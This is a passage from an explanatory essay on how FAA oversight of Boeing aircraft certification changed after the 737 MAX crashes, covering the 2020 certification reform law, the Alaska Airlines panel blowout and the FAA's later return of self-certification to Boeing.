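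During the 20-month grounding, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Heavier scrutiny therefore did not guarantee an independent check.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information. For a system that controls the aircraft without a command from the pilot, this includes how it works and how it can fail. The FAA must approve a company's choice of representatives and give them advisers, and the company may not interfere with the representatives' work. Before delegating certification of a critical design feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

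The law changes the payoffs for both sides. A company that withholds such information now breaks an explicit duty, and the FAA has to look at certain assumptions even if nobody raises a concern. But Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general had concluded in a 2021 audit that "much work remains".

### Delegation returns

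The FAA also took back the job of certifying individual planes. Each new plane needs a certificate showing that it matches the certified design and is safe to fly, and Boeing's staff had issued these on the agency's behalf. The FAA began issuing them itself for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but Boeing's representatives continued to do delegated design work.

The final inspection would not have revealed the danger of MCAS, because the planes that crashed had the software Boeing designed for them. The inspection can also miss manufacturing errors. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, about two months after delivery. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and left out the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA had certified this plane itself, at a time when it was issuing all MAX certificates. Nobody had recorded the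 panel's removal, so an inspector reading the records would not have known to look there.

The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month after that accident, but has since raised the limit to 47. In September 2025, it began to let Boeing issue certificates for new MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that FAA and Boeing inspectors made similar findings, and that in July 2026 the FAA decided to return the whole task to Boeing. The FAA plans to have its own inspectors look for defects earlier in production, which could be a better use of their time. In October, it certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, after years of delay, according to *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries* (Holloway, 2026).

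The FAA and Boeing inspected in alternating weeks, so the FAA could compare its findings directly with Boeing's. The findings were similar, but Boeing knew that the FAA would be back the following week, so this similarity does not show how carefully Boeing's staff will inspect once the FAA has stepped back.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and the NTSB later found that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA had missed this. Over the next three years, the FAA nevertheless delegated most of the remaining certification work on the MAX to Boeing. A disaster can force a regulator to check more, but the reasons for delegating remain, and each year without an accident makes the extra checks seem less necessary.

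The 2020 disclosure duties still apply, and the return of final inspections does not mean that Boeing has gone back to reporting too little about its designs. A better sign of relapse would be the FAA again handing back design reviews it had chosen to keep, without first checking whether the system had changed. The FAA could guard against this by announcing that it will examine a fixed share of delegated design work, chosen at random, regardless of Boeing's record or how routine Boeing says the work is.
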